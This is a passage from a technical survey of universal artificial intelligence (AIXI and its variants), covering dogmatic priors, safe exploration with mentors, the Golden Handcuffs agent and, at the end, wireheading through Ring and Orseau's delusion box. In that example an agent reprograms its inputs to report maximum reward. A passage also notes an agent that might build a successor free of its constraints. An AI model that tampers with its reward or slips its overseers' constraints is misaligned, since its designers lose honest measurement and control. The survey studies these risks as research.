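where $\pi_\xi$ is the Bayes-optimal policy. No policy has a smaller weighted average shortfall than $\pi_\xi$, and the share of one environment cannot exceed the total. As $\tilde\pi$ approaches the best possible average reward everywhere, $\pi_\xi$ must do so as well. The division by $w_\nu$ can make this very slow. If an environment has a 100-bit program and a weight of $2^{-100}$, the bound is uninformative until the average shortfall on the right is smaller than that.

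Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. The class of all computable environments has no self-optimizing policy, because it includes a pair of environments in which the first action fixes the reward at 1 or 0 forever. The action that leads to 1 in one environment leads to 0 in the other, so no policy does well in both. Hutter's result for ergodic environments also requires an agent that looks further and further ahead as it ages, which an agent with a fixed discount factor $\gamma$ does not do. For example, an agent with $\gamma=0.4$ that considers only the dud and the jackpot, at weights ⅔ and ⅓, values trying B at 0.467 and never tries it, although neither machine has a penalty for mistakes.

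In the full class, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the true value with probability 1, but its estimates for actions it never takes need not improve. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not always approach optimal behaviour in computable environments, so it may accurately predict a poor result. Adding a rule that forces exploration helps AIXI approach optimal behaviour, but also makes it take actions it considers dangerous.

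### The dogmatic prior

Switching universal machines changes the number of errors that Solomonoff's method makes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy, however bad, they construct a universal prior that makes AIXI keep following it. For example, one such prior makes AIXI always press A.

1. Start with any universal prior and its mixture $\xi$.
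2. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows the policy, and pays 0 forever from the first deviation. AIXI's hypothesis class contains $\nu$, because a program can approximate $\xi$ from below and can compute the policy.
3. Form the new mixture $\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so the new prior is universal too.
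4. Apply Bayes' rule. While the agent presses A, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. The weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, about 99 percent.
5. Compare the actions. Pressing A is worth exactly what it was worth under $\xi$. Any other action earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 0.0099.

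AIXI therefore presses A as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If $\xi$ is the mixture of the three button machines, pressing A is worth ½ and trying B is worth less than 0.006 for every $\gamma$, so AIXI presses A no matter how patient it is.

A predictor with a bad prior recovers because it sees the correct next symbol whatever it guessed. But an agent that never tries an action gets no evidence about it, so a mistaken belief about that action is permanent. Even in a simple task where an agent earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem because predictions of later punishment do not affect its choices.

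Leike and Hutter agree that their universal machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one that could be used to rule them out. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the probability distribution he needed does not exist. Requiring short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one does not help much either. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine can simulate the standard machine with an interpreter of 7 bits. The interpreter in the other direction must describe the policy, but "always press A" has a very short description. The intelligence score has the same weakness. For a suitable choice of machine, the policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum, and an AIXI built on a different machine scores close to zero. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI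 is a relative theory of intelligence.

Faster hardware cannot fix the problem, because the proof already allows unlimited computation. A smaller hypothesis class does not necessarily fix it either. The original construction requires the class to contain something as complex as the mixture $\xi$, which few practical classes do. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) removes this requirement by giving each environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows a chosen policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. It then moves most of the weight to the twins. A bounded Bayesian agent can fail in the same way if its class contains such twins. A class of ergodic environments cannot contain them, because ergodicity rules out permanent punishment.

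### Approximations with no known error

No version of AIXI is computable, whatever the universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If a program computed AIXI's actions, another program could use it to build an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent takes the computed actions, and reward 1 forever once it takes any other action. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so its expected reward in this environment would approach 0. But the environment has some positive weight $w$ in the prior and no observation would contradict it, so deviating would always be worth at least $w$. Once the expected reward fell below $w$, AIXI would have to deviate to maximize reward, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

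Limit computability is a weaker requirement, but there are two obstacles to meeting it. One is ties between actions. The other is that some programs in the prior eventually run forever without producing another observation. No procedure can remove them all, so the agent always assigns some probability to its environment ending. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while action $\beta$ gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent using this definition prefers $\beta$. Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines, even an epsilon-optimal agent of this kind is not limit computable.

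They repair the definition by counting every reward the agent receives, whether or not the environment ends later. With this definition and nonnegative rewards, an action's value is a ratio of two quantities that a program can approximate from below. An epsilon-optimal agent needs only to approximate each action's value to within $\varepsilon/2$ and choose the highest, so exact ties no longer matter. This agent is limit computable on every universal machine, even if its permitted error shrinks toward zero over time. The universal prior causes most of the difficulty, and planning causes less. If the agent knows its environment, which is computable and never ends, and its discounting is also computable, a program can compute an epsilon-optimal policy by looking ahead until the remaining rewards hardly count.

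Convergence is of little practical use if the error at a given time is unknown. Suppose that the jackpot program needs a trillion steps to output its first reward. Until then, an approximation of the universal prior contains only the dud and the fuse. At $\gamma=0.9$ it values trying B at 0.36 and recommends A. When the jackpot program produces output, the value rises to 0.543 and the recommendation changes to B. Nothing in the first trillion steps indicates that this change is coming. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states that such convergence is extremely slow and has no direct practical use. Leike and Hutter's theorem implies nothing about a program that must act by a deadline.

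### AIXItl and the cost of proof

To obtain a guarantee at a finite time, Hutter considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. If these limits applied only to the environment programs in the prior, the agent would still have to search through all sequences of actions and observations to plan. In chess, this agent would be sure to match only players that search by brute force within the time limit, and such players are very weak.

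AIXItl instead compares complete agents. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its own expected future reward under the universal mixture. Hutter admits only programs that can be proved, in a fixed formal system, never to overestimate their value. AIXItl first generates every string of a chosen length $l_P$ and keeps the programs for which one of these strings is a valid proof. It discards programs longer than $l$. In every cycle it runs the remaining programs for $t$ steps each, sets the estimate to zero for those that have not finished, and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. Some admissible programs give estimates arbitrarily close to the optimal value, since a program that approximates the value from below and stops after a fixed number of steps cannot overestimate it.

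AIXItl takes on the order of $t\cdot2^{l}$ steps per cycle. With $l=100$, it may have to run about $10^{30}$ programs before each action. Checking the proofs beforehand takes on the order of $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$ steps, which is usually far more, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

After every history, AIXItl's claimed value is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overstates its value. The guarantee covers only claimed value, so it excludes a program that plays chess brilliantly but has no provable estimate of its prospects. Hutter doubts that good decisions can be made without some kind of justification, but accepts that turning the justification into a provable bound might take unreasonably long. The agent may also switch programs in the middle of a game, and the new program must then continue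 a plan it would not have made.

The comparison also favours AIXItl because it uses about $2^l$ times as much computation as its rivals. A machine able to run AIXItl could run far larger programs that the theorem does not cover, so the theorem does not show that AIXItl is bounded-optimal in Russell and Subramanian's sense. Bad priors also remain a problem. Under the dogmatic prior, a program that plans to deviate cannot report a value above 0.0099 without overstating it, so with generous limits AIXItl will follow the dogma too.

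### MC-AIXI-CTW and its small worlds

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) gave up universality to get a program that could run. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the universal prior with a mixture of context trees. A context tree predicts the next bit of the agent's experience from the most recent bits, and the number it uses can vary. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if that bit is 1, but the last two if it is 0. As in AIXI's prior, simpler hypotheses have more weight. There are about 210 billion trees of depth 6 or less, but an algorithm called context tree weighting averages over all of them with computation per bit proportional to the depth, so predictions don't take longer as the agent's history grows.

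To plan, the agent samples possible futures from this mixture and builds a search tree from them, mostly sampling actions that have looked good so far and occasionally trying the others. As the number of samples grows, the estimated values converge to those of an exhaustive search to the same depth. Unlike the universal prior, this model can be evaluated exactly by a computer, so the only error in planning comes from the limited number of samples.

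The prediction guarantee holds if the trees are deep enough and the next observation and reward depend, by a fixed rule, only on the current action and the last $n$ cycles. The total expected squared prediction error over $T$ cycles is then of order $\log T$, so the average error goes to zero. The estimated value of any fixed policy converges in the same sense. The guarantee does not cover an environment that shows a code in the first cycle and requires it in the thousandth, unless the trees reach that far back.

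Veness and colleagues further assume that the environment is ergodic and apply Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies to argue that the agent's behaviour also becomes optimal. They acknowledge that the argument is not completely rigorous, because the theorem covers countable mixtures and theirs contains uncountably many models. The argument also assumes that the search gets as many samples as it needs and that the planning horizon reaches the end of the agent's life.

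The real agent can look ahead only a small, fixed number of cycles, which removes AIXI's reason to explore. With the button machines and a horizon of three cycles, pressing A is worth 1.5 and trying B first is worth 1.43. This comparison is the same in every cycle, so the agent never tries B, although a lifetime of five cycles would justify trying it. Veness and colleagues therefore replaced AIXI's built-in balance between exploring and earning reward with a separate rule for exploratory actions, and no optimality theorem covers that rule.

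They tested the agent on small problems that required it to learn the rules and plan at the same time. In one maze of four cells, every observation was identical, so the agent had to infer its position from its own moves. In another problem, the agent had to open one of two doors, for a reward of 10 or a penalty of 100, and could first listen for a tiger at a penalty of 1. These tests showed that a design inspired by AIXI could work, but they could not test AIXI's claim to generality because the agent relied on context trees, which lack that generality.

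### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed removing the exhaustive planning instead. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a universal mixture over environments and predicts its own actions. It estimates the value of each action by assuming that it will then behave as it predicts, and takes the action with the highest value. As its behaviour improves, its predictions and the values based on them improve too. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares this to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent corrects its value estimates step by step from experience.

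Self-AIXI converges to the same value as AIXI under suitable assumptions, including that its hypothesis class contains the environment and that it explores enough to learn about the environment. The button machines show why it must explore. Suppose the agent has pressed A for so long that it expects to keep pressing A whatever happens. At $\gamma=0.9$, trying B is then worth only 0.414, because the agent does not expect to take advantage of a jackpot if it finds one. So it presses A, which confirms its prediction. This dogmatic belief about its own behaviour can keep the agent pressing A even if its beliefs about the machines are reasonable. Self-AIXI shows that learned habits can replace exhaustive planning, but it is still uncomputable because it uses the universal prior, and it has no error bound for a program with a limited number of steps.

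### Worlds larger than the agent

Each of these guarantees of good behaviour requires a grain of truth, or something very close to it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* emphasizes that an agent with a grain of truth makes predictions that converge even in a world that keeps changing, without the ergodic or fixed-memory conditions. But a program with limited memory in a large world usually lacks a grain of truth.

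Prediction then gets worse in a measurable way. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and let $D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)$ measure how far the predictions of a hypothesis $\rho$ diverge from the truth over $n$ cycles. For any mixture, Veness and colleagues prove that

$$\text{total expected squared error}\;\le\;\min_{\rho}\Big\{\ln\frac{1}{w_\rho}+D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\Big\}$$

Suppose a light comes on with probability 0.6 in each cycle, but the agent's hypotheses allow only 0.5 and 0.9. The agent settles on 0.5. That hypothesis's divergence from the true distribution and the total squared error both grow by about 0.02 per cycle, without limit. The prediction guarantee therefore holds only with an added error, which is small per cycle if the best available hypothesis is nearly right.

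The quality of the agent's actions has no such protection. Suppose the machine is a jackpot but the agent considers only the dud and the fuse. It values trying B at no more than 0.4, so it presses A forever. All three machines give ½ for A, so its predictions are all correct, but it gets only half the reward it could have. An agent that lacks a grain of truth may therefore do arbitrarily badly without ever seeing evidence that its hypotheses are wrong.

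*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the normal condition of any agent inside its world. It models the world on systems like Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells in which simple local rules can carry out any computation. The agent is a finite region of the grid, and the world outside it is always larger, so adding capacity never removes the limit. Guarantees should therefore describe something other than convergence to a fixed optimal policy, which may be out of reach. The agent may do better to keep adjusting an approximate policy.

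Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal when judged by interactivity, an objective that rewards behaviour that grows more complex while staying predictable from the agent's past. An agent that maximizes ordinary reward from a machine that always gives the same reward loses nothing when it stops learning. Their experiments also suggest that continual learning is hard for standard methods. Deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

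Another response is to drop the claim that any hypothesis is true. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider treating AIXI's mixture as a useful way to pool predictors. Some of the predictors eventually stop making predictions, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. One can interpret the missing part as the chance that the agent dies, or as complete ignorance of what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter show that a cautious way of averaging under ignorance gives the same value as Leike and Hutter's repaired definition, in which an environment that has ended gives no further reward. In one of their examples, an action gives a reward of 2 instead of 1 but has an even chance of ending the interaction each time, and each cycle's reward counts half as much as the previous cycle's. Always choosing that action has a value of ⅔, while always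 choosing the safe action has a value of 1.

This caution applies only where the hypotheses make no prediction. The agent that considers only the dud and the fuse makes a definite prediction for every action and assigns all of its probability to those two hypotheses, so nothing in its calculation makes it cautious about what it has left out.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a standard that does not require a correct model of the world. It compares how well systems perform with the same amounts of computational work and information. Sunehag calls a system's performance across all work budgets its grasp, and calls success that takes a lot of work grind. AIXItl, which may run $10^{30}$ programs to choose one action, succeeds almost entirely by grind. Like bounded optimality, this standard compares programs with one another and not with an unreachable ideal, but often no single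 program comes out best. One chess engine may play better on a small budget and another on a large one, in which case neither has the better grasp of chess overall.

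## Exploration, irreversible mistakes and deferring to a mentor

AIXI can settle for a poor policy because it stops experimenting once it expects experiments to lose too much reward. An agent that instead explores until it is sure to act optimally will eventually make an irreversible mistake if the environment allows one. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under one assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable environment ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

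### An agent that has to try everything

An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$ and with probability 1,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big]=0$$

The comparison starts from the agent's history so far, not from the beginning of its life. An agent in a trap therefore meets the standard, since no policy could do better from there.

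Jackpot and fuse machines both give a reward of ½ for pressing A, so an agent's history is the same on either machine until it first presses B. On a jackpot machine, an agent that never presses B gets ½ forever when it could get 1, so an asymptotically optimal agent must press B at some point. It therefore also presses B on a fuse machine. After that it gets no reward whatever it does, so it is optimal from then on.

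Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to actions that the agent has already tried many times. Suppose a recognizable situation keeps recurring, and the agent responds by following some computable rule for choosing actions for $m$ steps on $n$ occasions and then never again. Some computable environment behaves like the true one until the next such trial, and then gives the maximum reward of 1 forever. The agent's history is the same in both environments, so in the altered one it keeps passing up the maximum reward, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore repeat every such trial infinitely often. The proof assumes that the true environment never offers permanent near-maximal reward, because an agent that already had it would have little to gain from further trials.

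Suppose the agent keeps encountering a recognizable situation in which some sequence of actions would destroy it with probability at least $\varepsilon$. If it tries that sequence $n$ separate times, its chance of survival is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, this falls below 1 percent after 459 trials, and the agent makes infinitely many. The theorem is that for any event $E$, with probability 1, either $E$ happens or it becomes inaccessible. An agent that escapes destruction must therefore have lost all recognizable opportunities for it, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They point out that a person with a pen has the means of self-destruction, so losing every such means implies a great loss of ability. The theorem gives no time limit, and an agent that explores rarely might run for a very long time before its fatal trial.

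### The guarantee matters, not the computing power

The proof relies only on the guarantee that the agent will do well in the altered environments, not on how the agent computes its actions. Its conclusion therefore applies to any agent with that guarantee, whether slow or fast.

However, no program can guarantee optimality in all computable environments. As in the proof that AIXI is uncomputable, an environment can run the program and reward only the less likely of two actions, which leaves the program with at most about half of the available reward. A bounded agent can guarantee optimality only for a smaller class, and the argument applies if that class includes the altered environments. Building an altered environment takes a counter, a test for the recurring situation and a copy of the rule being tried, so even a modest class may include the altered environments for simple rules, such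 as driving forward at a cliff edge. The conclusion holds unchanged for such a class, and a larger class only adds to what the agent must try.

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI lacks the guarantee. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of ½, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with probability ½ that action 1 will always give 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 drops to 1 in 103, and another try is worth less than 0.46. The agent then stops trying action 1, even if it would have given 1 from step 101. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to leave such possibilities untested, as one of them did when he wondered as a child whether jumping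 from high enough would let him fly. AIXI has no guarantee of safety either, since its prior determines whether it stops experimenting before or after a fatal experiment. The dogmatic prior rules out nearly all experiments, good and bad.

### Assuming that every mistake is reversible

Textbook reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity, under which an agent that tries everything loses only time. Theorists measure this loss as regret, the reward an agent misses compared with following the best policy from the start. If regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step goes to zero. When environments can contain traps, no agent can achieve sublinear regret in all of them.

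A common way to explore is to press a random button some of the time. An agent that does this on 1 percent of steps at a two-button fuse machine has less than a 1 percent chance of an intact fuse after 1,000 steps. The regret bound doesn't cover this machine because it assumes ergodicity. Cohen and colleagues compare that assumption with the more familiar one that measurement errors follow a bell curve. Methods that assume a bell curve often do only slightly worse when the real errors differ, whereas a method that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically in a world with traps.

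The assumption holds for a game or simulator that can be restarted. Parents also try to make it nearly true for their children, by letting them risk a broken arm while they learn but not a broken neck.

### Exploring through a mentor

An agent can also leave the exploring to a mentor who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that sometimes lets a mentor, either a person or a trusted program, choose its actions. Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. Its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep learning at a constant rate forever, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In the long run, its value is at least as high as the mentor's.

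In experiments, Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. Its exploration is safe, but when it acts on its own beliefs, a wrong generalization can still lead it into a trap.

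In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) deal with this by making the agent assume the worst. Their agent collects its most probable hypotheses until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, say 95 percent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. For any event $E$ that has never happened, one hypothesis matches the true environment until $E$ occurs and predicts zero reward ever after. No observation before $E$ can distinguish this hypothesis from the true environment. If $\beta$ is high enough to include it, the agent either finds another action or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most $(1-\beta)/(c_E w_\mu)$, where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$ and $c_E$ is the weight of the zero-reward hypothesis relative to it. This bound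 holds even if the designers cannot describe $E$.

Dividing by $w_\mu$ again makes the bound very weak, unless $\beta$ is extremely close to 1. Letting the mentor act alone for a long time first would help, because experience raises the weight of the true environment.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect by changing only the rewards the agent considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also includes environments with rewards as low as $-L$, for some large $L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects more of them if it carries on as before, but believes that anything new might lead to $-L$. It therefore has little to gain and much to lose by trying something new, hence the name Golden Handcuffs.

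At each step $t$, the agent applies these rules in order:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a turn, the mentor continues.
2. If the agent's estimate of its best achievable value, $V^*_\xi(h_{<t})$, is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
3. With probability $\eta(t)=t^{-1/3}$, a randomly selected mentor takes over for $H(t)=\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, a turn known as a rollout.
4. Otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest expected value under $\xi$.

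Suppose the agent at the button machine gives one thousandth of its weight to a machine that gives a reward of ½ for A, but −1,000 forever once anyone presses B. Trying B is then worth at most $0.999-1=-0.001$, even if the agent is otherwise certain of a jackpot, so it presses A, which is worth ½. If a mentor presses B during a rollout and receives 1, this rules out the punishing machine, and the agent can then press B itself. The punishing machine has the same effect as the dogmatic prior, except that a mentor can supply the missing evidence.

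The capability theorem compares the agent with its mentors. For every $\epsilon>0$,

$$\frac{1}{T^{2/3+\epsilon}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\#\big\{t\le T:\ \max_{\tau}V^{\tau}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\mathrm{GH}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\ge\epsilon\big\}\Big]\;\longrightarrow\;0$$

Here $V^{\mathrm{GH}}_\mu$ is the agent's true value, and $\tau$ ranges over the mentors whose chance of selection is not negligible. The expression in square brackets is the number of steps, out of the first $T$, at which some mentor would do better than the agent by at least $\epsilon$. This number grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, so the share of such steps goes to zero. Like asymptotic optimality, the theorem compares policies from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap that no mentor could leave would satisfy it.

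Protection against traps comes from the safety theorem. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell from the history and the latest action whether $E$ has just occurred. There is a constant $C$ such that

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ before a mentor does}$$

The universal prior contains environments that behave normally until $E$ occurs and give a reward of $-L$ from then on. Describing $E$ takes about $K(E)$ extra bits, so the agent assigns these environments a probability of roughly $2^{-K(E)}$ or more. If the probability of permanent $-L$ is $p$, the agent's value is at most $1-(L+1)p$, which is −1 or lower once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. With $L=999$, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent disaster is enough to lower the value to −1. The agent then takes a more familiar action if it has one and otherwise defers to a mentor.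 This protection wears off gradually after a mentor has caused $E$. If $L$ is a thousand times the required minimum, the agent cannot cause $E$ itself until the mentors have done so 36 times.

The required $L$ doubles with every extra bit in the description of $E$, and the guarantees weaken as $L$ grows. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the value falls to −1 is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$. With $L=1{,}000$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $w_\mu=2^{-100}$, this is about 7 million steps over the agent's whole life. Their detailed regret bound contains the term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$, which for the same $L$ exceeds $T$ until $T$ is about $2\times10^{20}$. The bound is uninformative before then, though the agent may do much better than its bound.

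### How much work the mentors do

The random rollouts alone leave many actions to the mentors for a long time. Near step one million, a rollout starts with probability 0.01 on each step that the agent controls, and with $\gamma=0.99$ it lasts $13.8/0.06$, or about 230 steps. The agent therefore acts for about 99 steps on average between rollouts, and the mentors choose $230/329$, or about 70 percent, of all actions.

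| Step | Chance of a rollout starting | Rollout length | Mentors' share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| $10^6$ | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| $10^9$ | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

At one action per second, the agent reaches step one million in about twelve days and step $10^{12}$ in about 32,000 years. A less patient agent needs less help. With $\gamma=0.9$, for example, the mentors' share near step one million is only 19 percent. A schedule with less help from mentors might work in practice, but the theorem covers only this one.

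The theorems also assume that the mentors are safe wherever they take over. A mentor must know a safe action but need not recognize every dangerous one. But it may have to take over in a situation that the agent and the other mentors created, and that it would never have got into by itself. A surgeon who never makes a fatal cut may still be unable to finish someone else's operation safely. Ebtekar and Cohen say that how far mentors can meet this requirement needs study. They also note that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. Finally, the agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it cannot reach an achievement that has a short description and is beyond every mentor.

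### What an approximate value does to the guarantees

A computer can easily run the schedule and hand control to a mentor, but it cannot compute the mixture $\xi$, the best policy under it, or whether the value has fallen to −1. Wyeth and Hutter show that when rewards can be negative, a program cannot in general even approximate the standard value function from below. A running estimate may then be too high, which is the more dangerous error here.

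Suppose first that every estimate is within a known distance $\delta$ of the true value. The safety theorem still holds if the agent defers at $-1+\delta$ instead of −1, because any action it then takes has a true value above −1, which is all the proof requires. With $\delta=¼$ the agent defers at −¾, and the bound on the number of such deferrals doubles. The capability theorem holds in a weaker form. Errors in choosing actions add up over the agent's horizon, so the agent may fall short of the best mentor by a further $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is 0.2 for $\delta=0.001$, but for $\delta=¼$ it exceeds the whole range of rewards, so a useful capability guarantee requires much more accurate estimates than the safety guarantee does.

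But a known $\delta$ is hard to get. With $L=999$ and a 0.2 percent chance of permanent disaster, the true value is no higher than −1. An agent that estimates it from 1,000 sampled futures has a 13.5 percent chance of sampling no disaster, and its estimate may then be as high as 1. Running the programs in the universal prior for a limited time has the same weakness, because a program that predicts disaster may be too slow to finish in that time. When the size of the error is unknown, the safety theorem fails, because one overestimate at the wrong moment is enough to let the agent cause $E$.

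Cohen and Hutter could recover a guarantee for a program that halts by restricting the hypotheses to environments that a program can simulate within set limits on time and memory, and by protecting only against events that a program can detect within similar limits. Their algorithm for an epsilon-optimal version of their pessimistic agent is intractable unless the set of hypotheses is very simple. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate the universal prior well enough to make their own design practical. *Announcing AIXI Labs* describes plans to apply conservative variants of AIXI to agents based on language models.

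Other results don't use the universal prior but make stronger assumptions about the problem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs to get the chance of avoiding it in every round. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding it in all of them. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in the standard setting, where there are no catastrophes, then both the regret and the rate of asking can go to zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible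 Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to environments with infinitely many states and irreversible changes. Their agent applies what it has learned in one state to similar states, so the guarantee depends on similar states having similar dangers.

### Planning for the worst without a mentor

All the Bayesian agents above need a grain of truth. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as an attempt to remove this requirement. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value across the set. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on small betting problems and Newcomb's problem.

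In one two-armed bandit problem, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets each arm's chance of a reward at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It does so even after a long run of success with arm 1, since the mechanism might lower arm 1's chance once the agent switches. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2, so the first agent's advantage is only over agents with worse priors.

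The trap bandit matches the problem of exploration more closely. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In a risky world, each pull of the better arm may also lose 1,000, with a probability of 1 percent inferred from the reported losses. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives the reward more often, but does not assign a probability to the world being risky.

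| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage in risky worlds only over a Bayesian agent whose prior is badly wrong. Even after learning which arm gives rewards more often, a Bayesian agent avoids that arm if it assigns the risky world a probability above about 4 percent, because the expected penalty outweighs the extra 0.4 per pull. When nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The infra-Bayesian agent identifies the better arm but then avoids it for the rest of the run in case that arm is trapped.

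A mentor who pulled the better arm a few hundred times could settle the question, but this agent has no mentor. Its regret also grows linearly, so its average regret per round does not shrink to zero. Aryal and colleagues have so far tested the agent only on problems without states, in which a catastrophe is a large one-off loss and the next round offers the same choices. They have not tested it in an environment with a trap that it cannot leave.

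## The wireheading argument, from ideal maximizers to trained policies

In the exploration problems above, the agent always receives the reward its designers intended. In practice, reward passes through cameras, forms and software, and a capable agent might interfere with any of them. Wireheading, or reward tampering, means gaining reward by interfering with its measurement or delivery. The argument that an ideal reward maximizer will do this is short and hard to fault. It applies to a trained policy only if the policy maximizes reward, as AIXI does by definition.

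### The delusion box

The standard formal version dates from 2011, when Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gave four variants of AIXI control over their own inputs. The paper places a delusion box, which runs any program the agent chooses, between each agent and the world. Each action consists of an ordinary action $a^e_t$ and a program $d_t$. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent sees $o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$. At first the program passes every observation through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so it cannot penalize the agent for changing it.

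The reinforcement-learning agent adds up the rewards it observes, so it programs the box to report a reward of 1 every time. It need not be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since the reward is 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

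$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work yields a reward of ½, a probability above two thirds is enough, but if it yields 0.9, the agent may need to be 91 percent sure.

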